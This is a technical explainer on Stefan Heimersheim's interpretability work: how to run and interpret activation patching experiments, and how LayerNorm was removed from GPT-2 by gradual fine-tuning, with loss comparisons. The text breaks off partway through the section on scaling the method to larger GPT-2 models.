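# Stefan Heimersheim's Interpretability Methods at Apollo Research: Activation Patching and LayerNorm Removal

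## The two contributions and the background they need

Stefan Heimersheim is a researcher in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. In 2024, he and fellow interpretability researcher Neel Nanda wrote a guide to activation patching, an experiment in which a researcher copies internal numbers from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. In another 2024 work, Heimersheim showed that GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, can work without LayerNorm, a rescaling step that occurs throughout most language models and makes them harder to analyze. He gradually switched off the LayerNorm layers during about two hours of further training, and the resulting model predicts text almost as well as the original.

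### Heimersheim's career and the dates of the two works

Heimersheim came to interpretability from cosmology. His Cambridge PhD thesis in astronomy, *Constraining reionization*, is dated January 2024 and uses radio signals to narrow down what early galaxies were like. He had already co-authored a 2023 paper on automating the search for circuits, the sets of model components that together carry out a particular behaviour. According to his FAR.AI profile page, he worked at Apollo Research, then at FAR.AI (another AI safety organisation) until February 2026, and is now at Google DeepMind.

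Apollo Research is a London organisation that tests AI systems for deception. It also did interpretability research because, according to its 2023 hiring notice, examining a model's internals along with its behaviour should give stronger assurance than examining behaviour alone.

The patching guide is only loosely an Apollo work. An earlier version, titled "Everything Activation Patching", went to scholars of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, in July 2023, according to the guide's forum version. The paper, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), came out in April 2024 with no affiliation for either author and a personal e-mail address for Heimersheim. A month later, Apollo Research (2024) reviewed its interpretability output in *The First Year Of Apollo Research* and did not include the guide.

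Heimersheim probably joined Apollo in late 2023 or early 2024. He was there by May 2024, when he co-signed the organisation's one-year update, which AI Alignment Forum's *Apollo Research (org)* lists with its authors. Apollo published a long technical paper the same month, *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024). According to its contribution statement, he implemented most of the methods under comparison, ran the main experiments with a colleague and wrote most of the manuscript, which is months of work. He may well have been on Apollo's staff when the guide appeared, but the document it was based on is probably older than his job there.

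The LayerNorm work has a much clearer connection to Apollo. Heimersheim began the research at MATS, where he was briefly a scholar according to The Org's *Stefan Heimersheim*, and finished it at Apollo. He posted it on the forum LessWrong, as StefanHex, on 8 August 2024. The paper version, Heimersheim (2024), *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, followed in September with an Apollo affiliation, and Apollo hosts the code and the models.

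### What the field is after, and why it uses GPT-2 small

Anyone with a copy of a neural network can read every number in it, but training adjusts millions or billions of these numbers until the outputs are good, without recording what any of them is for. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work this out afterwards. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, sets the ambitious goal of a complete specification of the network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a later survey whose 29 authors include Heimersheim and Nanda, has a more practical emphasis. Sharkey and colleagues want to understand the mechanisms behind a network's capabilities to reach concrete scientific and engineering goals, including greater assurance about how AI systems behave.

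Much of this work happens on GPT-2 small. It has 12 layers, its weights are public, and it runs comfortably on a single graphics card, so a researcher can repeat an experiment thousands of times. Unlike toy networks trained for a single task, it writes recognisable English. Many researchers have used it, so there are earlier findings to check new results against. The best known is a circuit that lets the model finish "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary".

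Heimersheim calls GPT-2 small a "model organism", like the fruit fly in biology. Researchers don't study it for its practical use. In his view, fully understanding the mechanisms of any capable language model would be a major success, and whatever carried over to larger models would be a bonus. How much carries over is still an open question, which has become more pressing now that the leading models are far more advanced than GPT-2 small.

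### One prompt's way through the model

Both works depend on how a transformer turns a prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", into a prediction. GPT-2 and practically all large language models use this architecture.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words such as "The" and "is" get one token each; a rarer word such as "Colosseum" may take several. Each token then becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, which encodes what the token is and where it stands in the prompt. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Every later layer reads from the residual stream and adds its own result back, so that at the end the vector at each position is a plain sum:

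$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{start}} + \sum_{l=1}^{12} (a_l + m_l)$$

Here $a_l$ is what the attention part of layer $l$ added at that position and $m_l$ is what the MLP part added. An activation is any intermediate number or vector that the model computes, including each term of this sum.

Attention heads move information between positions. The model has to make its prediction at the last token, "in", but that token alone contains nothing about Rome. A head can copy information from the "Colosseum" tokens into the residual stream at "in". GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. MLP blocks are a natural place to look for stored facts, such as the one linking the Colosseum to Rome.

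After the last layer, the model converts the final vector at "in" into one score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. These scores are logits. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates every logit and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. If the logit of "Rome" exceeds the logit of "Paris" by 2, then "Rome" is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable, whatever the other logits are.

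Cross-entropy loss measures how well the model predicts the next token. For a single token it is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token is "Rome", the loss is 0.69 when the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 when the probability was 0.05. Researchers average this over a large body of text. The original GPT-2 small scores about 3.1 on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, which corresponds to a typical probability of between 4 and 5 per cent for the correct next token. A probability this low can still reflect good prediction, because ordinary text often has many reasonable continuations.

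### The basic patching experiment

A researcher might want to know which parts of the model supply the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome. The crude approach is ablation, which means setting some activations to zero and checking whether the model's answer gets worse. But besides the landmark, the activations encode other information, such as that the text is in English and that it is a statement about a location. Zeroing them removes all of it at once, so if the answer gets worse, the researcher cannot tell which piece of information mattered.

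Activation patching replaces the activations with others from a carefully chosen second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda set out the procedure in six steps:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one key fact: "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Choose the kind of activation to patch, for example the outputs of the MLP blocks.
3. Run the model on the first prompt, the source ("The Louvre is in"), and save those activations.
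4. Run the model on the second prompt, the destination ("The Colosseum is in"), but overwrite the chosen activation with the saved one. Everything downstream of the patch then runs as usual on the altered values.
5. Compare the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" with those of the unpatched run.
6. Repeat for every activation of interest, for example the MLP block of each layer in turn.

In an invented example, the unpatched Colosseum run gives "Rome" a logit of 14 and "Paris" a logit of 10. Patching the MLP output of layer 9 changes neither logit. Patching layer 3 gives 12 for each, so the model no longer favors either city. Layer 3 may then be where the model retrieves the fact, or a step on the way there. The patched output usually falls between the two unpatched ones, as it does here. A sweep over the MLP blocks of GPT-2 small takes 12 patched runs, and a sweep over its attention heads takes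 144. If the researcher patches one token position at a time, the two prompts should also have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one run has a clear counterpart in the other.

The choice of the second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Patching in activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates the parts of the model that track the language of the prompt. A researcher can find the parts that determine which attribute of the Colosseum the model recalls by pairing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with a version that prompts for the country.

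Activation patching predates Heimersheim and Nanda's paper. They cite more than twenty earlier papers that use some variant, the oldest from 2019, under names that include causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation. The literature lacked advice on interpreting the results, which are easy to misread. For example, a component might raise the logits of all city names whenever a prompt ends in "is in". It helps produce "Rome", but it behaves identically for the Louvre and the Colosseum, so patching it changes nothing, and a careless researcher would wrongly conclude that it plays no role. A patching result is evidence only about the difference between two prompts. It also depends on the choice of metric and the direction of copying, since patching Colosseum activations into the Louvre run can implicate different components from patching the other way.

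### What LayerNorm does and why it gets in the way

The account of the transformer above left out one operation. Before an attention layer or an MLP block reads the residual stream, a LayerNorm layer rescales the vector, and one more LayerNorm does the same just before the model computes its logits. With two in each of 12 layers and one at the end, GPT-2 small has 25. They are there to make training faster and more stable, but they stay active when the finished model runs. For a vector $x$ with $H$ entries, LayerNorm computes

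$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{x_1 + \dots + x_H}{H}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{(x_1 - \mu)^2 + \dots + (x_H - \mu)^2}{H}}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the entries and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. The vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and a shift that the model learned in training, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. (Implementations add a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero.) The model computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ afresh for each token from that token's own vector.

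For example, the vector (2, 4, 6, 8) has a mean of 5. Subtracting the mean leaves (−3, −1, 1, 3). The squares of these numbers average 5, and the square root of 5 is about 2.24. Dividing by 2.24 gives roughly (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34), which is the output when $\gamma$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.

If the input is doubled to (4, 8, 12, 16), the mean becomes 10, the centred vector (−6, −2, 2, 6) and the standard deviation 4.47. The output is again (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34). A linear layer's output would have doubled, so LayerNorm is not linear. The division by $\sigma$ is the only nonlinear step. A researcher can absorb the centring, scaling and shifting into the weights of neighbouring layers without changing what the model computes. RMSNorm, a common alternative in other language models, keeps the division and so is also nonlinear.

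LayerNorm makes interpretability harder when several components write to the same vector. Suppose the residual stream is (2, 4, 6, 8), and one attention head contributed (−1, 0, 0, 1) of it. After LayerNorm, the head's share of the result is its contribution divided by 2.24, or (−0.45, 0, 0, 0.45). Now suppose an unrelated component adds (−3, −1, 1, 3) to the stream. The total becomes (−1, 3, 7, 11), which has the same mean but a standard deviation of 4.47. The head's share is halved even though its contribution hasn't changed, so its effect on later components depends on everything else in the residual stream.

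Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues ran into this problem a few months before the LayerNorm post, when they tried to chart how the internal features of GPT-2 small influence one another. Every feature that enters a LayerNorm affects the standard deviation, which rescales every feature that leaves it, so a naive chart links every incoming feature to every outgoing one. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore gave the standard deviation its own node. The remaining links across the LayerNorm layers were then mostly one to one, which fits the arithmetic above, since little in a LayerNorm mixes features apart from the division.

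The final LayerNorm is a particular problem because it stops researchers from reading a component's output directly as an amount added to the logit of "Rome". Activation patching still works, since the patched run recomputes every LayerNorm downstream of the patch. Attribution patching, a faster approximation based on gradients, works less well, and Nanda concluded from working on it that "LayerNorm completely breaks things".

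Another concern was that LayerNorm might do some of the model's computation. Heimersheim points to work on toy models that solve problems requiring a non-linearity even though LayerNorm is their only one, and to a suggestion that language models use LayerNorm to regulate how confident their predictions are. If GPT-2 small did anything similar, an analysis that ignored LayerNorm would miss part of the computation. Researchers commonly ignored it anyway, replacing $\sigma$ with a fixed number, called a frozen scale, and hoping that little was lost. Heimersheim's fine-tuning experiment tested that hope by checking whether the model could learn to work with frozen scales everywhere.

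## How to run and read an activation patching experiment

Heimersheim and Nanda go through the choices behind a patching experiment one by one, beginning with the second prompt.

### Choosing the corrupted prompt

The clean prompt produces the behaviour under study, and the corrupted prompt is a variant that changes or breaks that behaviour. The guide's main example of a clean prompt is the sentence about John, Mary and the bottle of milk, which the model should complete with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification. A researcher can change the three names in the sentence (John and Mary … John) in several ways.

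| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| John and Alice … John | The answer is now Alice, still the second name | Where the model represents the names |
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer is now John, the first name | Both the identity and the position of the answer |
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer is now John, still the second name | The identity of the answer, but not its position |
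| John and Mary … Alice | No name occurs twice | Whatever depends on a name being repeated |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All names are new and none occurs twice | All components relevant to the task |

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, showed how much this choice can matter. The circuit for this task includes three "name mover" heads, which copy the answer into the prediction. Zhang and Nanda missed most of these heads when they corrupted the last of the three names, but found all three heads in almost every variant of the experiment when they corrupted the first two names instead.

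Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploring an unfamiliar behaviour because they help to pin down what each component tracks. To confirm a circuit, a researcher should use a wide range of prompts that varies everything the circuit supposedly handles, then patch corrupted activations into every component outside the circuit, which will leave the behaviour intact if the circuit is complete.

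Neither zero ablation nor mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over a dataset, needs a second prompt. The guide recommends patching over both because it isolates a single difference and uses values from a real prompt, which tend to keep the model closer to its usual states.

### From the residual stream to single paths

The guide's rule of thumb is to start with coarse patches. Patching the residual stream at one layer and one position replaces all the information accumulated there so far, which shows roughly where the relevant information is. The next step is to patch the outputs of single MLP blocks and attention heads. Researchers can then patch single neurons or the features of a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into parts that are easier to interpret. In large models, attribution patching can speed up the search.

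Path patching is the most fine-grained method. An ordinary patch affects every later component, whereas path patching lets the new value reach only one chosen receiver. Suppose that patching head A changes the output, and that head B reads from A. A might act only through B, or it might write to the output directly while B just strengthens or weakens the signal. Ordinary patching of single components cannot distinguish these cases, but patching only the direct path from A to the output can, because it has an effect only in the second case.

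### Denoising and noising

Denoising copies clean activations into a run on the corrupted prompt. If the clean behaviour returns, those activations were sufficient to restore it. Noising copies corrupted activations into a run on the clean prompt. If the behaviour breaks, the activations they replaced were necessary to maintain it. The two methods can give quite different results, even though they look symmetrical.

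Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with a made-up circuit in which components A and B feed into C, and only C is connected to the output. In the AND version, C works only if both of its inputs are clean. Denoising just A or just B does nothing, because the other is still corrupted, while noising either one breaks the behaviour. In the OR version, one clean input is enough, so denoising either A or B restores the behaviour. Noising just one does nothing, because the other still supplies a clean signal.

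| Circuit | Denoising one component at a time finds | Noising one component at a time finds |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C only | A, B and C |
| C = A OR B | A, B and C | C only |

The guide's account of noising the OR circuit mistakenly refers to denoising twice. The text reads "only denoising C restores the output" and then credits denoising with finding one component. It should say that only noising C breaks the output, so noising finds one of the three components.

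In real transformers, an AND arises when a later head depends on an earlier one, and an OR arises when several heads can do the same job. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result for an idealised model. In that model, whether patching a component flips a decision depends on one quantity, and whether removing the component flips it depends on another. The two quantities are generally unrelated, so neither result predicts the other.

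A second invented circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the second layer reads the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random pairs of words.

Noising shows that both words' embeddings (their starting vectors), the head's output and the neuron's output are all necessary. Denoising one component at a time finds only the neuron. Restoring the head's output brings back "Nobel" but leaves "Peace" corrupted, and the neuron depends on both. Restoring the neuron's output is enough, even with the head and the embeddings still corrupted, because its clean output already contains the result of everything before it.

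A successful denoising patch therefore identifies a cross-section of the circuit, meaning a set of components or connections that all the relevant information must pass through. With path patching, a researcher can restore the behaviour by denoising two paths at once, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron. To preserve the behaviour when noising, the researcher must leave both of those paths clean, as well as the path from the head to the neuron. These three paths make up the whole circuit, and noising finds them all because nothing in this circuit has a backup. In a circuit with OR gates, noising one component at a time would miss some.

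### Choosing a metric

Most patches change the output only partially, so a researcher needs a metric for partial effects. Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most. For the example sentence, this is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", so it doesn't change when a component raises the logits of all names equally. It also suits the architecture because components add vectors to the residual stream and, apart from the final LayerNorm, each addition raises or lowers the logit difference by a fixed amount.

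Probability behaves differently. If the model had only two possible answers, the probability of the correct one would depend on the logit difference $d$ as follows:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

Suppose a patch raises $d$ by 2. How large that effect looks depends on the metric and on the starting point:

| Metric | Starting at $d = -1$ | Starting at $d = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −1 to 1 | 4 to 6 |
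| Log probability | −1.31 to −0.31 | −0.018 to −0.002 |
| Probability | 27% to 73% | 98.2% to 99.8% |
| Accuracy | wrong to right | right to right |

The same contribution changes the probability by 46 percentage points in one case and by less than two in the other. Log probability works better when the correct answer is unlikely, but it flattens out once that answer is much more likely than the others. It also rises when a component boosts both "Mary" and "John" at the expense of other words. Accuracy changes only when a patch switches the model's answer between right and wrong, so it can attribute to one component an effect that many produced together. It is more useful for confirming a finished circuit, where the question is whether the model still gets the answer right.

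To make prompts comparable, researchers often convert the logit difference into a recovered fraction. Zhang and Nanda do this for denoising as follows:

$$\text{recovered fraction} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The result is 0 if the patch did nothing and 1 if it fully restored the clean behaviour.

The guide warns in particular that logit difference can rise when a patch merely damages the model. A corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so pushing all the model's predictions towards uniformity raises the logit difference. Suppose the clean run has a difference of 4, and the corrupted run gives "Mary" a logit of 10 and "John" 14, a difference of −4. A destructive patch that lowers both logits to 8 raises the difference to 0 and the recovered fraction to 0.5, even though the logit for "Mary" has fallen. Looking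 at the two logits separately reveals the problem. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several metrics anyway, since each takes little compute compared with running the model.

### Results that mislead

Some attention heads mostly contribute little until another head is disabled. If a researcher disables a name mover head that normally adds 1 to the logit difference, these backup heads may add about 0.7 in its place, a figure the guide takes from research on this "Hydra effect". The measured loss is then only 0.3, which is usually still visible but much smaller than the head's normal contribution.

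Some attention heads consistently make the model worse at the task. A circuit that includes half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can therefore appear to match the full model's performance or even exceed it. One remedy is to measure KL divergence, which compares the model's full output distributions and penalises deviations in either direction. But it also picks up many changes unrelated to the task, and Heimersheim and Nanda call the problem unsolved.

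Denoising can produce false positives when one part of a model detects a problem and another part resolves it. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) looks for heads that resolve contradictions between the examples in a prompt. Patching clean activations into heads that only encode the contradiction removes the contradiction, so these heads wrongly appear to resolve it. The paper instead uses direct logit attribution, which estimates how much each head's output adds directly to a logit.

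A patching result applies only to the kind of prompts used in the experiment. A circuit that explains how GPT-2 small handles "John and Mary" sentences may not explain how it handles names in a news story.

### What Zhang and Nanda measured

In the forum version of the guide, Heimersheim and Nanda describe it as a record of their "experience and opinions". Zhang and Nanda's systematic comparison of patching methods, published seven months earlier, provides experimental support for some of the advice.

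They mainly compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. Gaussian noise adds large random numbers to the embeddings of the key tokens, while token replacement swaps in a similar item, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. They tested both on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, restoring groups of neighbouring MLP layers. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with Gaussian noise, but the peak was hard to see with token replacement. The noise peak was two to five times as high, depending on how many layers they restored together. This matters because an influential 2022 study relied on Gaussian noise to locate factual recall in the model's middle MLP layers.

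Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use. On clean name sentences, the name mover heads gave the correct name 0.58 of their attention on average. Token replacement preserved this pattern but swapped the two names' roles, while noise left the heads' attention divided between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally guide the name movers recovered the full logit difference under token replacement (1.04) but only about half of it under noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't dismiss the results obtained with noise. On some arithmetic tasks, token replacement gave the sharper peak.

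The choice of metric also changed the results. With token replacement, the last token of a fact's subject had 4.33 times the effect of the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Using probability also missed one of two heads known to harm performance on the name task. The corrupted run gave the right name a probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03, and a head needed a drop of about 0.027 to count as detected.

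These measurements support the guide's preference for real corrupted prompts and for logit difference. They don't test its advice on denoising and noising, since Zhang and Nanda only patched clean activations into corrupted runs.

### Patching part of an activation

Many researchers think that a model stores a feature as a direction in activation space, spread over many neurons. They therefore patch only the part of an activation that lies along one direction, often one learned by an algorithm. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange, Nanda and colleagues, 2024) showed how this can go wrong.

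An invented activation with two entries shows how patching along a direction can mislead. The first entry differs between the prompts, but it doesn't affect any later component. The second would affect the output, but it is 0 for both prompts. The activation is (2, 0) on the source prompt and (0, 0) on the destination prompt. Patching the whole activation produces (2, 0) and leaves the output unchanged. Patching along the diagonal direction (1, 1) produces (1, 1), which changes the output because the second entry is now 1, a value it had in neither run. The patch has activated what Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway, and a researcher could easily mistake the diagonal for the direction the model uses.

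They found this in GPT-2 small on the name task, where a learned direction in one MLP layer reduced the logit difference by 46.7 per cent. The reduction fell to 13.5 per cent once they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect later components. Patching the entire MLP activation increased the logit difference by 8 per cent. A direction learned in the residual stream kept most of its effect, reducing the logit difference by 140.7 per cent before the same removal and 127.5 per cent after it. They recommend patching at bottlenecks such as the residual stream, and not judging a direction only by its effect on the output.

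In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.) They show that a good direction can also fail the test. In Makelov and colleagues' own toy example, the supposedly correct direction loses 80 per cent of its effect. They also note that the MLP direction flipped the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. But they agree that the geometry behind the effect is common, and in their own experiments a direction in the residual stream changed the answer as intended about 70 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the MLP, so the practical advice still holds whether or not the effect is called an illusion.

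Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, cite the guide for standard activation patching and compare learned directions against patches of the whole activation. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In the invented example, the other diagonal, (1, −1), moves the second entry to −1, which exactly cancels the first diagonal's effect.

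Common training objectives favour such parts because they keep rewarding a larger effect. In one small model, a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Most of this excess disappeared across fourteen models when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the input's real effect instead of maximising the direction's own effect. So a learned direction that has a larger effect than the whole activation is weak evidence that someone has found the model's own feature.

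### Other papers that build on the guide

*reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for studying reward models, which score language models' answers during training. Following the guide, it distinguishes noising, as a test of necessity, from denoising, as a test of sufficiency. It also warns that zero ablation puts the model in unnatural states. The clean input is a preferred answer and the corrupted input is a rejected one. Two such answers usually differ in many ways, so by the guide's reasoning a patch between them traces a mixture of properties.

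Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, used denoising to study why a small Llama model answers some multiple-choice questions correctly when given one identity, such as "good student", but wrongly when given another. Early MLP layers and middle attention layers had the largest effects. They replaced logit difference with the correct answer's logit minus the average over all four options, arguing that a simple logit difference misses components that work by lowering the wrong answers' logits. That objection holds for a metric that uses only the correct answer's logit, but not for logit difference as the guide defines it. Their measure is exactly three quarters of the average logit difference between the correct answer and the three wrong ones. Using only denoising is a more serious limitation, because they could have missed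 components that work only in combination.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the guide's AND and OR argument most directly, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They searched for circuits in GPT-2 small with both noising and denoising, then sorted the connections by which search found them. Connections found only by noising should belong to AND gates, and those found only by denoising to OR gates. They added a third type, ADDER gates, whose inputs contribute independently and should be found by both searches.

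They then removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing one connection from an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one from an OR gate did little damage, and removing a second from an ADDER gate added substantially to the damage. This fits the guide's account, although the single removals partly repeat the test used to sort the connections. ADDER gates also contributed the most to the output, so the guide's two examples leave out what may be the most important case.

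Chen and colleagues also combined noising and denoising in one search. Removing the resulting circuits damaged the model more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone, which suggests that the combined search missed less. But the two kinds of circuit reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well when run on their own.

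## How to remove LayerNorm from GPT-2

LayerNorm is nonlinear only because it divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$. Heimersheim's method therefore replaces $\sigma$ with a constant, trains the model until it has adapted, and merges the remaining linear operations into the next layer.

### Freezing the scale and folding away the rest

With a frozen scale $\bar\sigma$, the layer computes

$$y = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\bar\sigma} + \beta$$

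Suppose $\bar\sigma$ is 2.24, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are 1 and 0 as before. The vector (2, 4, 6, 8) still produces (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34). Doubling the input to (4, 8, 12, 16) now doubles the output to (−2.68, −0.89, 0.89, 2.68), whereas ordinary LayerNorm left the output unchanged. The attention head in the earlier example contributes (−0.45, 0, 0, 0.45) to the output, whatever other components add to the residual stream.

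Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by a fixed matrix $C$. If the next layer multiplies its input by $W$ and adds $b$, the two layers together compute

$$W\left(\gamma \odot \frac{Cx}{\bar\sigma} + \beta\right) + b = \left(\frac{W\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\,C}{\bar\sigma}\right)x + (W\beta + b)$$

The matrix and the constant on the right can replace $W$ and $b$, which makes the LayerNorm layer redundant. The final LayerNorm is an exception because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the last vector into logits. Changing that matrix would also change the model's input, so the released model keeps a fixed linear layer in place of the final LayerNorm.

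The released files still contain layers labelled LayerNorm so that standard software can load them. According to the *Model Card for gpt2_noLN*, the constant under the square root in these layers, normally tiny, is $10^{12}$. The layer therefore divides every vector by about $10^6$, and a learned scale of $10^6$ cancels the division. Some interpretability software resets this constant when loading the model, which ruins the output unless the researcher sets it back to $10^{12}$.

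### The 2024 procedure

Heimersheim had reason to expect that a fixed number might work. In 2023, he and a colleague had observed that $\sigma$ varies little between tokens, except that it is much larger for the first token of a prompt and for the end-of-text token, which separates documents.

Even so, when Heimersheim froze all the layers at once, the loss either became undefined or stayed far above 20. A model that gave all of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of 10.8. When he froze the layers a few at a time and trained in between, the loss still jumped, sometimes to about 20, but it usually came back down.

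He first ran 16 OpenWebText prompts through the model to estimate two frozen scales for each layer, one from the first tokens and one from all the others. His most successful run, v4, then followed this schedule:

| Training step | Change |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fine-tuning begins with every LayerNorm intact |
| 200 to 420 | Freeze the LayerNorm before each MLP block, one every 20 steps |
| 440 to 660 | Freeze the LayerNorm before each attention layer for queries and keys only, one every 20 steps |
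| 680 to 1,010 | Freeze it for the values as well, one every 30 steps |
| 1,040 | Freeze the final LayerNorm |
| 1,060 | Drop the separate scale for end-of-text tokens |
| 1,160 | Drop the separate scale for first tokens |
| 1,200 | Stop |

Query and key vectors determine which tokens an attention head attends to, and value vectors carry the information it copies from those tokens. One LayerNorm normally feeds all three. Heimersheim noticed that the values were more sensitive to freezing, and training was more stable when he froze them after the queries and keys. Between the two stages, the model uses the frozen scale for queries and keys and the real standard deviation for values.

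First tokens needed their own scale in every layer, while end-of-text tokens needed one only for the values. Both exceptions must eventually be removed, because a layer that switches between two scales is not a single linear map and so cannot be folded into the next layer.

Each step processed 491,520 tokens (480 sequences of 1,024), so the whole run used about 590 million. It took roughly two hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics card. The learning rate rose to 0.0006 over the first 100 steps and then declined gradually.

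### What removal cost GPT-2 small

Fine-tuning on OpenWebText lowers a model's loss on OpenWebText whether or not LayerNorm is removed. Heimersheim therefore fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-2 small with every LayerNorm in place, using the same 1,200 steps and learning-rate schedule. He tested the models on unseen OpenWebText pages, on The Pile (a more varied collection of text that includes code and legal documents), and on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most likely of four endings to a passage.

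| Model | OpenWebText loss | The Pile loss | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 small | 3.095 | 2.856 | 29.56% |
| Fine-tuned control | 2.966 | 2.850 | 30.01% |
| LN-free v4 | 3.000 | 2.900 | 29.51% |
| LN-free v1 | 3.130 | 3.057 | 29.17% |

On OpenWebText, v4 improved on the original by 0.095, but fine-tuning alone improved the control by 0.129, so removing LayerNorm worsened the result by 0.034. On The Pile, it worsened the result by 0.050. HellaSwag accuracy fell by half a percentage point, but random guessing scores 25 per cent, so the benchmark is not very informative for models this small.

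Heimersheim estimates from published scaling laws that a loss gap of 0.05 is like shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million. The estimate is rough, but a reduction of a fifth is substantial, and he does not expect developers of commercial models to accept it. The gap matters much less in a model meant only for research.

Removal went too fast in the v1 run, which froze all 24 LayerNorms inside the transformer blocks at step 50. Its loss on OpenWebText never fell below 3.1 afterwards, which left it worse than untouched GPT-2. Spreading the changes out more than in v4 did not help either. In v5, every change had its own step, which avoided the large spikes, but the model finished at a loss of 3.006. The v3 run, which lasted 2,450 steps, reached 3.010.

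Heimersheim could not fully explain the larger loss on The Pile. It might mean that LN-free models generalise less well to unfamiliar text, though removing LN also brought the losses on the two datasets closer together. He also could not explain why the loss in v4 and v5 began to rise again near the end of training, long after he had frozen the last layer. He evaluated the checkpoint with the best validation loss from each run.

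*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) repeats the sequential approach on a GPT-2-sized model whose attention can give some tokens a weight of exactly zero. The goal was a network simple enough for automated solvers to check. The researchers replaced all 25 normalisation layers over 3,400 steps and trained for another 1,600, using about 1.3 billion tokens in total. The loss rose by only 0.0087, but the baseline was the model before this extra training, so the figure may understate the effect of removing normalisation. After folding, the outputs of the folded and unfolded models seemed to differ because of rounding in 16-bit arithmetic, so anyone checking a fold should use higher precision.

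### From GPT-2 small to GPT-2 XL

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues removed LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2. The largest, GPT-2 XL, has 1.5 billion parameters and 97 LayerNorms. Heimersheim coordinated the project and mentored the other four authors, who worked on it through part-time research programmes.

The team's forum post, also called *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, reports that the 2024 method at first worked only on the small and medium models. On the two larger ones, the gradients exploded, meaning that they grew until the weight updates wrecked the model. One cause was that Heimersheim had measured the frozen scales in advance. The standard deviations drift during fine-tuning, so a layer's scale could be out of date by the time its LayerNorm was removed. Baroni and colleagues kept updating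 the average standard deviation during training and froze it only when they removed each LayerNorm.

They also added an auxiliary loss, a second penalty on top of cross-entropy, which pushes the standard deviations of different tokens towards one another:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lambda \cdot \text{mean}_{b,s}\left[(\sigma_{b,s} - \hat\sigma)^2\right]$$

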